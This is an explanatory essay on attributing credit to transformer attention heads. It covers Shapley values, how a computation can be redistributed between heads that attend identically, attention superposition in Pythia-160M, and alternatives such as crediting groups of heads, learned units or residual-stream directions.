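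The toy readers show how this can happen, since a head's Shapley value is the same with all three and so can't be used to predict the effect of removing the head. But a researcher who has the model can remove the head and measure the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what question the scores are meant to answer, then running the model repeatedly to answer it directly.

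*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" has a different meaning here, that the ranking orders every pair of features. The proof requires the Rashomon property, which means that equally good models disagree about which features matter. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, so a stable ranking has to be wrong about some models or leave some pairs unranked.

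Researchers can still rank the heads of one trained model on one well-defined measure. But a similar problem could affect broader claims, such as that one type of head matters more than another for a task. If retraining the model from a different random start reversed the order of the two types, no single ranking would be right for both versions.

### Two heads that attend identically

A head's credit can sometimes change completely while the model goes on computing the same thing. Take two heads in the same layer that always have the same attention pattern, so that both place weight $A_{ij}$ on position $j$ when they write at position $i$. Let $M_h = W_O^h W_V^h$ be the output map of head $h$, the matrix that turns the state it reads into what it writes. The two heads together write

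$$\sum_j A_{ij} M_1 x_j + \sum_j A_{ij} M_2 x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(M_1 + M_2)\,x_j$$

The rest of the model depends only on the sum of the two maps, so we can add any matrix $\Delta$ to $M_1$ and subtract it from $M_2$ without changing what later components receive. The attention patterns also stay the same, since they come from the queries and keys. The heads have to be in the same layer, because otherwise other components could read the first head's output before the second head's output was added.

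Suppose two heads write 3 and 2 along the direction that favours the right answer. In a second model they write 10 and −5, and the output is the same as the first model's on every prompt. With a linear reader, removing the first head lowers the score by 3 in the first model and by 10 in the second. Removing the second head lowers the score by 2 in the first model but raises it by 5 in the second. The Shapley values also change, from 3 and 2 to 10 and −5.

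These numbers correctly describe each model's weights, and anyone pruning the second model would want to know that its first head is worth 10. But they can't describe how the intact models compute the answer, because the two models have different numbers even though they compute it identically.

Work can be shifted between heads only within limits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that a head's output map has a rank no higher than the length of its value vector, so the head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream. That length is 64 in GPT-2 small, so two heads can have a combined map of rank 128, which neither could implement alone. The shift from 3 and 2 to 10 and −5 stays within the limit if both heads can already write along the direction in question, because it requires no new directions.

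Even when the combined map has the full rank of 128, it can be split between the two heads in many ways. Any invertible 128-by-128 matrix can mix the heads' value vectors without changing the combined map, provided the output matrices undo the mixing. Mixing within a single head leaves that head's map unchanged, so subtracting those cases leaves $128^2 - 2 \times 64^2 = 8{,}192$ independent ways to change the split.

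Training may make some splits unlikely. Weight decay, for example, is a common penalty on the squared size of the weights. If a head turns an input of 1 into a write of $m$ by multiplying one value weight by one output weight, the smallest possible sum of their squares is $2|m|$. For two such heads whose writes sum to 5, the smallest possible total is 10 if the writes are 3 and 2, 4 and 1, or 5 and 0, but 30 if they are 10 and −5. Weight decay therefore discourages writes of opposite sign, but it doesn't favor any one of the other splits.

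Real heads rarely have identical attention patterns, so a trade will usually change the output somewhat, by the difference between their attention weights multiplied by the part of the map that moved. Suppose all the relevant information is at one position, where the heads' weights are 0.80 and 0.78. Shifting a write of 7 to the first head then changes the total by 0.14, compared with a total of 5. Each head's separate effect would change far more, but the model would behave almost as before.

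Heads that attend to different positions can also have more than one equivalent arrangement. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of one head that attends only to position 1 and another that attends only to position 2. Two heads that each attend to both positions could produce the same total. If their attention weights are 3/4 and 1/4 for one head and 1/4 and 3/4 for the other, the required maps are

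$$\frac{3M_1 - M_2}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3M_2 - M_1}{2}$$

Although this alternative exists, training consistently produced the version in which each head attends to its own position. So even when many splits are equivalent, training can favor one of them.

### Do real computations span several heads?

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for units of computation that don't coincide with heads. They call it attention superposition when one unit spans several heads in a layer and one head takes part in several units. To find the units, they trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of simple units whose combined output matches the original layer's as closely as possible. In Pythia-160M, each replacement has about 6,000 units, while the original layer has 12 heads. Each unit can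 write along only one direction, and only 64 are active at any token.

He et al. calculated how much each original head contributed to each unit, and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of it. About half of the units in Pythia-160M came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. Elsewhere they report that only about 25% of units span several heads. This count implies about half, so the lower figure probably leaves some out.

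One of these units predicts "you" when the current word was followed by "you" earlier in the text. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to this unit. But when He and colleagues measured induction as a whole, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 only 0.62. A head can therefore dominate a behaviour on average and still contribute about as much as another head in particular cases.

The replacement is designed to favor narrow, rarely active units, so a good fit doesn't prove that the original layer computes with those units. The fit is also imperfect. In one comparison of training methods, the best version left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained.

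Bushnaq and colleagues divide up the model's own weights instead of using a replacement. They studied a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one. Training selects pieces so that as few as possible are necessary on any given input. The model must also keep working when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

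In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, no query or key piece was confined to a single head. They call this only indirect evidence, because a piece can have weights in a head without doing anything important there. They then tested attention to the previous token. One head specialises in this, but most of the others in the layer also do it to some extent. Removing one query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, whereas removing other query pieces had almost no effect. They consider this strong evidence that the computation is distributed across heads.

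The experiment shows that these heads respond to a common signal, but it is weaker evidence that they form a single unit. The piece is necessary on 96.7% of tokens, and because the method rewards using few pieces, it could merge parts that are nearly always needed together, even if the heads use them for different purposes. The heads also seem to read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to. The test measured attention patterns, not how much the model's predictions depend on each head.

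In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) give more tentative evidence for coupled heads. They trained two-layer transformers, with eight heads per layer, to label images from 12,800 classes. Each head in the second layer attended to the right label with an average weight of about 0.8. When only one of these heads was active, sharpening its attention improved performance, but when all eight were active, the same change often made the model worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads are tightly coupled, unlike the additive heads in their earlier work, but call the evidence preliminary.

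Simply adding up the heads' votes could produce the same pattern. Suppose that on one image, three heads contribute votes of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1 for the right label. The total is 0.3, so the model answers correctly. If sharpening the third head's attention changes its vote to −1, the total becomes −0.6 and the answer is wrong, even if the sharper head does better on most other images. The votes still add up, but how large each one should be depends on the other heads.

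Singh and colleagues also found that heads can change their role while their weights stay nearly the same. Early in training, the model copied the label that appeared beside a matching image in the prompt. Later, it used its memory of the training data to pick the right label from those in the prompt. During this switch, the second-layer heads hardly changed, but the first-layer heads changed what they attended to. A second-layer head's contribution to either strategy therefore depends on the first layer's output.

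### Functions that sit mainly in one head

Measuring a single head is still a reasonable way to measure a function that depends mainly on that head. About half of He and colleagues' units come mainly from one head, and induction in Pythia-160M depends on head 5.0 far more than on any other. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece that helps the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there is". Most of the piece's weight is in one head, with less in a second and almost none in the others.

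The functions that researchers know best may be unusually well organised. The IOI circuit has groups of heads with distinct roles, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that other models and tasks may not. If a function is diffuse, the interaction between two heads mixes several relationships and is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore have to check whether heads are the right units for each behaviour.

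### Credit for groups, learned units and directions

A researcher can instead give credit to a group of heads. The two heads with identical attention write a total of 5 in both versions of the model, so removing them together subtracts 5 in either version. To find such a group, the researcher can compare the attention patterns of heads in the same layer across many prompts. But a group's credit can still depend on the rest of the model. On the IOI task, for example, the heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact and hurt when it is missing, so the researcher still has to choose which of these effects to measure.

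Learned units can also solve this problem. Suppose one piece of the value weights reads a single feature and passes it equally to both heads. Deleting that piece removes the full 5 in either model, no matter how the heads' output weights divide it. Such units can also separate several functions within one head, which grouping heads can't do.

The units are hard to find and hard to trust. The replacement built by He and colleagues has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces, and most of its units are inactive. It handles one layer at a time, so it would miss a unit that spans layers. Bushnaq and colleagues' method accounts for the actual weights, but they have applied it only to a small model. For a single behaviour in a large model, removing groups of heads is much easier.

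Crediting a direction in the residual stream takes the least work, because the state's component along that direction is 5 however the heads divide it. Mueller notes that the whole residual vector can act as a bottleneck that earlier information must pass through, but such a large unit is hard to interpret. A single direction can be easier to interpret, though it may carry only part of the relevant information. Even if a direction accounts for the entire effect, finding where the information came from still requires looking at the heads and MLPs that wrote it.
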